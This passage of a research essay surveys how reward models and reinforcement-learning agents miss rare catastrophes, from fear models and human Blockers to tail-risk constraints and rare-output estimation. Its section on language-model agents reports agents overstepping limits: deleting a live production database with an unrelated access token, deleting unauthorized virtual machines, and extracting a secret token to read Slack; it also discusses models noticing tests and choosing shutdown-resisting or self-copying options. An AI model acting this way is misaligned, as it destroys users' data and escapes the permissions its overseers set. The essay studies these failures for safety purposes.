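*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) replaces the average with a comparison of whole distributions. It aims to make the trained model no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of cost. If the reference model gives the catastrophic answer once in 10,000 times, a trained model that gives it 1.4 percent of the time fails. Another option is to limit the average cost of the worst 1 percent of cases. That average would be 6.9 here. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) applies a measure of this kind to simulated navigation tasks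 and finds substantial violations among agents trained to limit average cost.

These methods protect against rare harms that the cost model scores as harmful. If it scores advice to pour water on burning oil at −0.1, the average, the worst 1 percent and the whole distribution all look safe.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies directly tests whether reward models miss isolated catastrophes, or how low they score the ones they have seen. Such a test would need hazards that the reward model can't have read about but whose true values the experimenters know. The experimenters could invent household chemicals and write a simulator that determines what happens when someone combines them. They could create 300 combinations that are fatal even though each ingredient is harmless in all its other uses, and pair each one with a harmless combination described in almost the same words.

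They would train reward models on comparisons from this world and vary what the models learn about the fatal combinations:

- In the first condition, the data contain no example of the combination and nothing about its mechanism.
- In the second, they explain the mechanism but contain no example.
- In the third, they contain one comparison in which the fatal combination loses.
- In the fourth, they contain 100 such comparisons.

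Also testing real hazards, such as pouring water on burning oil, would show how much a model has already learned about them from its general training. The researchers could repeat the experiments with stated amounts instead of comparisons, with a separate cost model, and with uncertainty estimates.

The experimenters would first check whether the reward model ranks each fatal combination below its harmless counterpart. If it ranks all 300 pairs correctly in a given condition, they can be 95 percent confident that it would misrank fewer than 1 percent of similar hazards. They would also measure the gap between the two scores, which they can express as the risk of death that a gain of 0.1 elsewhere would outweigh. Finally, they would have a language model choose the highest-scoring of 10, 1,000 and 100,000 candidate answers and count the deaths in the simulator.

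In the first condition even a perfect reasoner could only guess, so failures there would merely confirm the argument about unseen cells. The second condition is the most informative. If reward models avoid the fatal combinations after reading only how the chemicals react, they can foresee catastrophes without an example, and the case for pessimism is much weaker. If they succeed only in the third and fourth conditions, someone has to find each hazard first. And if they score a death only about 7 units below a harmless result even after 100 comparisons, finding the hazards won't be enough, and developers will need some other way to convey how bad they are.

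## Evidence from safe reinforcement learning

Agents in simulators can cause disasters without hurting anyone, so researchers can watch directly how they learn about danger. The basic experiments date from 2017 to 2020 and use video games and simple simulated robots. Most of them test whether an agent keeps avoiding a danger that it, or a person watching it, has already encountered, which is an easier problem than the unseen spike.

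### Why agents return to disasters

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates Q-values. The agent stores its experiences in a replay buffer, usually one that keeps only the most recent ones, and trains the network on random samples from it. For each sampled step, training moves the estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ is the next state.

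Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) explain in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* how smooth value generalization can make an agent repeat its worst mistakes. Once the agent learns to avoid a disaster, it stops producing examples of it, and new experiences push the old examples out of its replay buffer. Later updates still change the network's weights, so its value estimates for the disastrous states can drift back up. A value table doesn't have this problem, because changing one cell doesn't change the others.

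Keeping every experience only slows the process. If an agent causes 100 disasters early on and then behaves well for 10 million steps, disasters make up about one in 100,000 of its examples. With 32 examples per update, the network trains on a disaster about once every 3,000 updates.

Lipton and colleagues built a small game, Adventure Seeker, to show the effect. A player on a hill has a position between 0 and 1 and moves 0.01 left or right at each step, with some random noise added. The reward equals the position, so it is higher near the top, but a player who goes past either end falls off and the game ends. At position 0.99, a step to the right leads to a fall half the time, and a step to the left does so about 2 percent of the time. A sensible player climbs most of the way and turns back before the edge.

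The DQN quickly learned to do this. With further training, it collapsed into always moving right, which takes a player from the middle of the hill over the edge in about 50 steps. Rewards rise steadily until the drop, so without examples of falling, the buffer contains only evidence that further right is better. The DQN misses the dip in value just beyond the best actions, as in the example of the medicine that works better at higher doses until it becomes toxic. Lipton and colleagues give a similar example of a robot barber that earns more for a closer shave.

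A large penalty doesn't prevent an agent from forgetting how bad an action is. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) declared the bottom of the screen off-limits in the video game Pong and set a penalty for entering it that was larger than the best score an agent could earn. The agent learned to stay away most of the time, but its rate of violations levelled off above zero because it had to keep entering the area to relearn how bad it was.

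The networks described earlier that memorized rare photographs trained on a fixed dataset that always contained those photographs. An agent produces its own training data, so the data contain fewer disasters as its behavior improves.

### A separate memory for danger

Lipton and colleagues address this with a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability $F(s)$ that a state will lead to a catastrophe within $k$ steps. After each catastrophe, the agent puts the last $k$ states into a danger buffer and the earlier ones into a safe buffer. The fear model trains on equal numbers from both, so dangerous examples never become rare in its training batches. The agent then subtracts $\lambda F(s')$ from the target $y$, where $\lambda$ scales the penalty. With $\lambda = 40$, a 50 percent chance of catastrophe lowers the target by 20.

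In Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Replaying the catastrophes more often, without a fear model, did not improve on an ordinary DQN.

In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, some fear models with a small $k$, which looked only a few steps ahead, warned too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues got better results with $k = 20$. The fear model also raised scores in all three Atari games they tested, where they counted each lost life as a catastrophe. But in Seaquest the agent died about as often as without the fear model, perhaps because it could gain more points by taking the risk.

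They also prove that when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy is in a dangerous state at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time, an accurate fear model lowers the average reward by at most $\lambda\epsilon$. With $\lambda = 40$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, that is 0.04.

However, the danger buffer starts out empty, so the method can't prevent the first catastrophe, only later ones. The agent has to cause some catastrophes to fill the buffer, and a person or a system has to recognize them as catastrophes.

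### Blocking an action before it happens

Saunders and colleagues wanted agents to learn without causing any catastrophes. A person watched an agent play for 4.5 hours, blocked each catastrophic action, substituted a safe one and penalized the agent. A second network, the Blocker, learned to imitate these decisions and then replaced the person. The team set a low threshold for blocking so that the Blocker would rarely miss a catastrophic action.

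| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Catastrophes with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Dying on the first level | One in 10,000 frames, down from one in 200 |

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Pong, the Blocker also stopped agents it had not trained with, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden area. In Road Runner, where the catastrophes were more varied, an agent found situations that the Blocker misclassified.

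Having a person block catastrophic actions weakens premise 4, that catastrophes seldom or never appear in the data, because each blocked action becomes a labelled example of a catastrophe without the catastrophe taking place. But the person has to recognize the danger beforehand. Someone who believed that water puts out every fire would let the household robot pour it on burning oil. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that a player can avert at the last moment.

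Human time is the other limit. To be 95 percent confident that the Blocker misses fewer than one in 1,000 catastrophic actions, a developer needs to test it on about 3,000 such actions without a miss. If the agent attempts one every ten minutes, someone has to watch for 500 hours, and attempts become rarer as the agent improves. Saunders and colleagues calculate that their method would need years of human time on other Atari games.

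### Familiar lava in new places

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents in dangerous environments and then tested them in new ones. Each environment was a 5-by-5 grid with one goal, which gave a reward of 1, and one square of lava, which gave a reward of −1. They considered running out of time an acceptable failure and entering the lava an unacceptable one.

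Agents that were perfect in training still walked into lava in new grids, even after training in 1,000 grids. They had encountered lava many times, so the sampling problem doesn't explain the failure. They received each grid as raw pixel values, and the rule "don't step onto the red square" was apparently not the simplest pattern that fitted the training grids. The rule would probably have been much easier to learn from a description that listed what lay on each neighbouring square. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents generalized perfectly in similar grids, but only after training in 10,000 grids.

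Two changes helped considerably. The first was averaging the Q-values of nine separately trained networks. In one test grid, one of the nine gave its highest Q-value to stepping into the lava, but the averaged Q-values favoured a different action. The second was a blocking classifier, trained on labelled training steps, which made the agent try its next-best action whenever it classified the first choice as catastrophic. With more than 100 training grids, agents with a blocker reached the goal less often than ordinary agents, possibly because the blocker also stopped many safe moves.

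In CoinRun, a game of running and jumping, combining five agents trained on up to 200 levels didn't significantly reduce catastrophes. Kenton and colleagues suspect the reason is the longer delay between an action and the catastrophe it causes. An agent in the grid enters the lava one step after choosing to, but an agent in CoinRun jumps and lands in it several steps later, and can't change course in the air.

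The five agents' estimates still contained a useful warning. Kenton and colleagues combined the average $\mu$ of the estimated values with their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$U = \alpha\mu + \beta\sigma$$

Including the disagreement $\sigma$ improved the prediction of an imminent catastrophe when the agents had trained on only 10 levels. It helped less with more training levels or when predicting ten steps ahead. The weaker result at ten steps limits its practical value in this game, because one step before the lava the agent is already falling. A human warned at that point could save the agent only by doing something the agent can't do itself.

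### Finding rare failures with weaker agents

Developers can also look for failures before they deploy an agent, but random tests are a slow way to find rare ones. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand up without falling. After about 300,000 training episodes, a typical agent fell once in 110,000 tests. At that rate, a developer would need about 330,000 random tests, more than the number of training episodes, for a 95 percent chance of seeing a fall.

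Early in training, agents fall much more often. Uesato and colleagues used those falls to guide the search:

1. During training, record how each episode started, how far training had progressed and whether the agent failed.
2. Train a network to predict failure from these records.
3. Draw many possible starting conditions and test the final agent on the one with the highest predicted risk.
4. Repeat with new draws until the agent fails.

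They tried this on five agents for each of two tasks. The table gives medians, so the savings don't exactly match the other columns.

| Task | Random tests needed to find a failure | Guided tests needed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving around a track without hitting a wall | 1,000 | 5 | 198-fold |
| Standing without falling | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100-fold |

The same predictions can speed up estimates of how often an agent fails. If the developer tests some starting condition 100 times as often as it naturally occurs, each failure there counts as a hundredth of a failure. Estimating the humanoid's failure rate within a factor of three, with 95 percent confidence, took 15,000 guided tests instead of 510,000 random ones. The estimates also help developers choose between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 never fell during the random tests, so those tests gave no basis for choosing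 among the 36.

This is strong evidence that a deliberate search can find events that random sampling misses. The earlier proof about unseen cells applied only to sampling that ignores what the cells contain, whereas this search uses information about their contents from the weaker agents. As Uesato and colleagues acknowledge, the search depends on the final agent failing in ways related to earlier failures. Suppose early versions of the household robot drop lids and spill water. A predictor trained on their records will favour tests with heavy lids and full buckets. If no burning pan came up in training, the records give the predictor no evidence that a burning pan is worth testing. Even a test that includes a pan of burning oil will miss the danger unless the simulator models what water does to it.

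### Learned cost models in 2026

Recent work on safe reinforcement learning usually gives the agent a cost as well as a reward, for example a cost of 1 for every step in a dangerous area. A cost model is a network that learns to predict which states are dangerous, much as the fear model does.

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) combines a cost model with a world model. One part of the agent chooses nearby subgoals that the cost model rates as safe. Another part learns to reach them, using the world model to predict a few steps ahead and the cost model to check whether the predicted states are safe. Because unsafe states are rare, the cost model is trained on a balanced store of safe and unsafe states, similar to the fear model's two buffers.

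In one test, a four-legged robot had to get through a C-shaped maze without coming too close to the walls. After 30,000 random steps, the cost model recognized only 20 to 30 percent of the hazardous states, and it took about 500,000 steps to become competent. Early in training, the agent therefore relied on a model that missed most of the danger, which is acceptable when a mistake loses one point but not when it is fatal. The robot could sense its own position and joints but not the walls, so its cost model had to learn which places in this maze were dangerous, and most of that knowledge would be useless in a new maze.

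The trained agent reached the goal 88 percent of the time, with an average cost of 15.2 per episode against a limit of 25. Three competing methods also stayed within the limit but never reached the goal, mainly because the robot stood still.

The average cost that Gorbov and colleagues report is within the limit of 25, but some of the results they averaged were over it. They report a standard deviation of 17.3. Costs can't be negative, so if all the results had been between 0 and 25, the standard deviation could have been at most about 14.

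### From average cost to the tail

The standard constraint in safe reinforcement learning limits the average total cost of an episode, so, like the limit on average harm in *Safe RLHF*, it allows rare but very large costs. An agent with a limit of 25 can incur no cost in 999 episodes and a cost of 20,000 in the next, since the average is 20.

Methods that look at the whole distribution try to close this gap. *SteinGate*, by Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), starts with a reference distribution that describes acceptable behaviour, including what share of episodes may exceed the limit. It then compares the agent's recent episodes with the reference and computes

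$$U = \text{risk under the reference} + \lambda \times \text{distance from the reference}$$

If $U$ is within a set budget, the agent trains to increase its reward. Otherwise, it trains only to reduce cost. This switch prevents a large enough reward from outweighing the danger, which can happen in methods that add reward and cost into a single score. Chemingui and colleagues prove that the risk stays within the budget with high probability if $\lambda$ is large enough for the size of each policy change.

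The experiments compared SteinGate with CPO, which limits average cost, and EVO, which fits a statistical model to the most extreme costs. In both tasks, a simulated robot had to reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards.

| Method | Point robot: episodes within the limit | Point robot: reward in those episodes | Car robot: episodes within the limit | Car robot: reward in those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
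| CPO | 25.8% | 19.2 | 25.7% | 22.9 |
| EVO | 98.8% | 3.7 | 99.7% | 3.2 |
| SteinGate | 98.7% | 9.8 | 99.8% | 12.7 |

SteinGate was about as safe as EVO and earned about 2.7 times the reward with the point robot and almost four times with the car robot. It would still handle an isolated catastrophe poorly, for two reasons. It replaces each cost by

$$\min(C/d,\,1)$$

where $C$ is the total cost of an episode and $d$ is the limit. With a limit of 25, costs of 26 and 20,000 therefore both become 1. Chemingui and colleagues do this deliberately, on the view that once an agent exceeds the limit, the exact amount is secondary. This is reasonable when the limit itself marks the disaster. When a small excess is a scratch and a large one is a death, the method discards the difference, as comparisons between answers do in reward models.

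It also depends on observing the costs. Chemingui and colleagues ran it with 8 to 32 episodes per check. If one episode in 1,000 is disastrous, 97 percent of 32-episode checks will contain no disastrous episode, and $U$ will not reflect the danger.

*BCPPO* (2026) notes that when events are rare, the data contain little evidence about the costs of some state-action pairs. It therefore trains several cost predictors on different random samples and penalizes actions on which they disagree. It rightly does not treat this disagreement as a probability of disaster, because the predictors, like the world models described earlier, may all miss the same hazard.

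### New instances and new hazards

Most tests of generalization in this field change the surroundings but keep the same kind of hazard. Kenton and colleagues, for example, moved the lava. *BarrierFormer* (2026) trained controllers to avoid obstacles in a space of one size and tested them with other sizes and obstacle densities. The controllers remained substantially safe, although performance usually fell in larger spaces. In one task from *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent enters a 9-by-9 grid with 25 obstacles in unknown positions. It can adapt to a new layout without retraining, but it has to learn where the obstacles are from the penalties it receives for stepping on them.

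*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) changed the agent's body instead. Its method, CARL, trains several models in varied simulations where catastrophic states are labeled. In a new environment, it penalizes a plan according to how many of the models predict a catastrophe. After training on cars between 0.05 and 0.1 units wide, CARL drove a car 0.2 units wide around a corner by slowing down and taking a wide turn, while the other methods hit the edge of the road almost every time. In Cart-Pole, the methods trained on poles 0.4 to 0.8 units long. Nearly every method failed on every attempt with poles of 1.5 units or more, and CARL's only advantage was keeping the pole up for longer. In all these tests, the type of catastrophe was the same as in training.

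Someone who knows a hazard can also teach an agent about it before the agent encounters it. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an agent that had to walk along a pavement to a goal without stepping into the street. Stepping into the street ended the episode, with no penalty or other signal of danger. A network received 38 short image sequences of an agent approaching a fatal area and 38 of an agent moving safely, then penalized a new agent for behaviour that resembled the dangerous sequences.

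The agents lasted between 108 and 135 of a possible 150 steps on average, depending on how close a resemblance triggered the penalty, compared with 115 for an agent without fear. They almost never reached the goal, so nearly all the episodes that ended early must have ended in the street. With an earlier kind of fear signal, based on single images, the agent lasted only 61 steps. That signal penalized the agent at every step, so ending the episode quickly became the best option. A few supplied examples can therefore make an agent somewhat more careful before it has experienced the danger, but still far from reliable at avoiding it.

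Saunders and colleagues' Blocker is the most successful case of this kind, since in two games the agent never experienced the catastrophe it learned to avoid. However, a person had identified the catastrophe beforehand. None of the experiments shows an agent avoiding a hazard that was absent from its training and that no person, label or simulator had identified. They therefore provide good evidence about seen spikes, including how agents forget them and how to prevent this forgetting, but almost no evidence about unseen ones.

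*Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (2026) lists as an open question how a robot can avoid unsafe behaviour in situations where collecting data is unethical or impractical. It suggests generating dangerous situations artificially, and having the robot stop or hand control to a person when it detects unfamiliar conditions. To produce a realistic fireball, the generator would have to model how burning oil behaves. A robot that stopped at every unfamiliar fire would not need such a model, but it would have to distinguish a burning pan from a burning bin.

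## Language-model agents: destructive commands and rare behaviour

A language-model agent runs commands on a computer to carry out a user's request. It has to tell one directory or database from another, much as the household robot has to tell one fire from another. Deleting a folder of temporary files is routine, but the same command can ruin a company if the agent runs it on the live database. In a value table with a row for each directory or database and a column for each command, deletion would be harmless in most rows and disastrous in a few.

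Agents are also getting larger jobs of this kind. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that these models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. A migration often ends with someone deleting the old copy of the data.

### How developers test for destructive actions

OpenAI and Anthropic publish a system card, a report on the model's tests, for each major model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test that plants a user's own changes and data where the model might overwrite them during a coding task. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models, scored 0.83 for avoiding this, slightly below the 0.88 of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The smaller Terra and Luna scored 0.81 and 0.73. When the test also required a correct solution, Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44.

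That test sets traps, so it doesn't measure how often a model destroys data in ordinary use. OpenAI measures that by simulating deployment. It takes its employees' past coding sessions, removes the last turn and has the new model write a replacement, while another model simulates the computer's responses. A monitor then rates any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval.

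Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, although the absolute rates were low. OpenAI suspects this is partly because Sol is more persistent at the highest reasoning settings.

The next major model did much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in realistic workplace software with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Every task has a safe solution. The table shows how often the models caused harm with and without a confirmation policy, a set of rules for when the model should ask for the user's approval.

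| Outcome | Sol | Astra | Sol with policy | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended harm | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |

In a simulated deployment on 54,218 internal coding tasks, the monitor flagged Astra at level 3 in 34 cases (0.063 percent) and Sol in 73 (0.135 percent). Astra showed awareness of a possible test in its reasoning more often than Sol did (9.6 percent of cases versus 2.8 percent), which could have made it behave better than in real use. Astra still had about 57 percent fewer flags than Sol when OpenAI excluded the cases where either model showed such awareness.

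Astra did worse than Sol in one category, searching more often for credentials such as passwords and access tokens. In one simulated case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares models from different developers on an internal computer-use safety benchmark. Astra failed 2.4 percent of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 9.5 percent, Claude Opus 5 11.5 percent and OpenAI's Sol 22.0 percent. OpenAI selected the tasks to provoke misbehaviour and ran all the models without their usual extra protections. Because OpenAI built the benchmark, it may favour the behaviour OpenAI trains for. The gap between Astra and Sol is therefore better evidence of progress than the gap between different companies' models.

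Anthropic ran two tests for destructive actions on Claude Mythos Preview, its April 2026 model, one using a synthetic backend and the other based on resampling. Anthropic states in its assessment of the later Claude Mythos 5 that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals.

### Why agents delete the wrong data

An agent may destroy valuable data because it doesn't know the loss would be disastrous (a value error), or because it knows how bad losing live data would be but thinks it is deleting something else (a location error). It may also know both what it is deleting and how bad the loss would be, and go ahead anyway. Only a value error is a failure of value generalization. A location error is an error in the agent's model of the world, as in the cases involving hidden facts in the section on how actions are described.

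The best-known incident of 2026 took place in April at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, described it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a single command to Railway, the company's hosting provider, which deleted the live database within nine seconds.

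PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. Railway didn't ask for confirmation before deleting the volume, and it kept the backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and customers arrived to collect cars that the rental businesses had no record of. The data was eventually recovered, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*.

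When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked. If that account is accurate, this was a location error. But The Verge advises caution about details that come from the chatbot itself, and Breunig (2026) argues in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything. A model writes such an explanation afterwards, in answer to an accusing question, and may produce a plausible story whatever the cause.

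The rest of Crane's account still favours a location error. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, and destroying the live database would not have helped with it. Nothing in the command or in Railway's response showed that the volume held live data.

The wording of the rule that the agent quoted from its instructions supports a value error. The rule banned destructive *git* commands, which act on a project's version history, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the agent had to generalize from one kind of destruction to another, and it may have failed. In its reply to Crane, it made the connection at once and described the deletion as far worse than the examples in the rule. The reply shows that the model could make the comparison, but not what the agent computed before the deletion. The *Deep Value Benchmark* found that models don't always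 use the concepts they have.

Even if its values were right, the agent should not have relied on a guess. Suppose deleting the volume is worth 1 if it belongs to staging and −10,000 if it holds live data. Deleting it is then worthwhile only if the chance of live data is below about one in 10,000, and the agent had done nothing to justify that much confidence.

OpenAI describes another deletion, from its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol. A user authorized the agent to delete three virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in the published summary. The agent couldn't find them where it looked, so it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It stopped their processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost, and stopped when the user objected.

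The agent had the names of the machines it was allowed to delete and picked others, so this was not a simple location error. It may not have known that machine 6 contained unsaved work. It may also have treated permission to delete three machines as permission to delete three similar ones, which would be a kind of smooth generalization. OpenAI generally attributes such cases to a mixture of overeagerness to finish the task and a habit of assuming that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed.

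Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5 during reckless and destructive actions and found signs that the model was aware the actions were transgressive. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of experiments on Mythos Preview, reports that strongly amplifying internal features associated with unsafe code made the unsafe behaviour less likely. Its explanation is that these features represent both the action and its bad connotations, so amplifying them triggers a refusal. Amplifying features for positive emotions made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often.

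These findings make complete ignorance an unlikely explanation, but an agent can know that it is breaking a rule and still greatly underestimate the harm. An unauthorized shortcut breaks a rule whether it destroys an hour of work or a company's whole database.

With OpenAI's confirmation policy, Sol's rate of destructive actions fell from 2.9 percent to 0.0, so Sol could recognize these actions well enough to ask about them or avoid them. But the policy may have specified which actions were serious, so the result doesn't show that Sol would have judged their seriousness correctly without it.

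A developer could separate the three explanations by replaying the moment before a deletion, say 1,000 times in each of three versions. The first would be unchanged, the second would add a line stating that the volume holds live customer data, and the third would also describe what losing the data would do to the company. If the deletions stopped in the second version, the agent had probably made a location error. If they stopped only in the third, it had probably made a value error. If they continued in all three, it was acting against what it knew. The added lines might make the agent more careful in general, so the developer should also test equally long lines about something harmless.

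Until someone runs such tests, the 2026 deletions are weak evidence that smooth value generalization misses catastrophes. Language models learn from text that often discusses databases and backups, so the danger of losing them is not new to the models. The incidents are better evidence that an agent can know about a danger in general and still cause the harm in a particular case.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

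At Astra's rate of 34 level-3 flags in 54,218 tasks, a million similar tasks would produce about 630. Neither model received a flag at level 4, which is for misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan. But the absence of flags in 54,218 tasks shows only, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below about one in 18,000. OpenAI warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

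In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures too rare to show up in a limited test. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that usually gets a safe answer may occasionally get a dangerous one. The chance that a given prompt produces the bad behaviour is its elicitation probability, $p$. A developer can estimate it by sampling many answers, or calculate the chance of one specific answer directly from the model's word probabilities.

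The method then works as follows:

1. Measure $p$ for each prompt in the test set.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to prompts rarer than any in the test.

If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, the straight line is equivalent to

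$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where the fit determines the constants $C$ and $k$. Suppose that the figure is 0.001 percent for the worst prompt in 100 and 0.01 percent for the worst in 1,000. These are $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$, so the exponent shrinks by a fifth with every tenfold increase in $n$.

| Worst prompt in | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
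| 10,000 | 0.06% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% | Forecast |

Small probabilities also add up across many prompts. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of getting at least one dangerous answer is 63 percent.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000.

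Forecasts based on the ten highest scores were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72 percent of them were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28 percent must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did worse. Its average error was 2.4 orders, and it underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the method based on the ten highest scores.

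In another experiment, closer to the behaviour of agents, Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing such an option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. In the cases that matter most, where no test prompt had made the bad option more likely than not, the errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18. They caution that multiple-choice answers might not match what a model does when it can act freely.

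The forecasts assume that test prompts come from the same distribution as deployment prompts, so the method doesn't cover users who change their behaviour in response to the model. They also assume that the straight line continues beyond the test. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, gives reasons to expect such a line far enough into the tail of a broad class of distributions, but it doesn't guarantee that ten scores from a small test are that far out.

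The extrapolation fails when a failure is isolated. Suppose that the prompts in the table behave as forecast, except that one in a million reliably triggers the disaster, while similar prompts never do. The true elicitation probability of the worst prompt in a million is then 100 percent, not the forecast 0.9. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99.9 percent chance of missing the bad prompt, in which case the ten highest scores are the same as if it didn't exist. The method relies on near misses, which occur when many prompts have a small chance of triggering the failure but not when the failure is isolated.

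The developer also has to specify in advance which behaviour to count, such as deleting a database, and so cannot measure how often an agent causes a kind of harm that nobody has thought of.

### Estimating one-in-a-billion outputs

A related line of research estimates the probability of a rare output directly, using information from inside the model. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied very small language models with one, two and four layers. They measured how often a model's top choice for the next token was a particular token, given random inputs generated in a precisely specified way. They found the true frequencies, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, by running each model about 4.3 billion times. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

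Their importance sampling methods use the model's gradients to find inputs that make the target token more likely. They test those inputs more often and reweight the results, as Uesato and colleagues did with their simulated humanoid. This fails if the search never finds an input that produces the target, because the estimate is then usually zero.

Another method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), estimates the probability of a target token without finding an input that produces it. It records the model's internal activity just before the output for random inputs, splits each record into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose the target token appears exactly when both parts are unusual, and each part is unusual in one input in 1,000. About 66 records then have an unusual first part and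 about 66 have an unusual second part, so roughly 4,300 combinations produce the token. The estimate is one in a million, although probably none of the real inputs produced the token.

That is correct if the two parts are independent. If they never occur together in practice, the true probability is zero. In the experiments, importance sampling generally gave the best estimates, and both approaches did better than ordinary sampling.

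How good an estimate is depends on which mistakes matter. Wu and Hilton score an estimate $\hat q$ of a true probability $q$ by

$$\frac{q}{\hat q} - \ln\frac{q}{\hat q} - 1$$

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high gets 1.4. Penalizing underestimates more heavily suits catastrophes, but an estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know in practice.

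Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replace this score with

$$\int_q^{\hat q} \frac{t-q}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and $\alpha$ controls how heavily the penalty weights underestimates relative to overestimates. At $\alpha = 1.5$ the two are weighted about equally, and higher values give underestimates more weight.

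They also propose GA-AMLS, a method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity and draws samples from it. At each stage, it keeps the samples that come closest to producing the target token, copies them and varies the copies, rejecting any change that would leave a copy further from the target than the samples it kept. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions kept at each stage. If the method keeps a tenth of the samples at each of nine stages, the estimate is one in a billion.

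On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, and QLD tended to overestimate their probabilities. GA-AMLS was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, GA-AMLS was the best method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did best because it tended to overestimate. A developer worried about a catastrophe might therefore reasonably choose QLD, even though it is less accurate.

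Both studies predict one token from tiny models, a much easier task than predicting whether an agent will delete a database after hours of work. Their assumptions about the tail of the distribution would matter in larger models too. Parulekar and Liu traced some of their worst underestimates to a mismatch between the fitted tail and the model's real activity.

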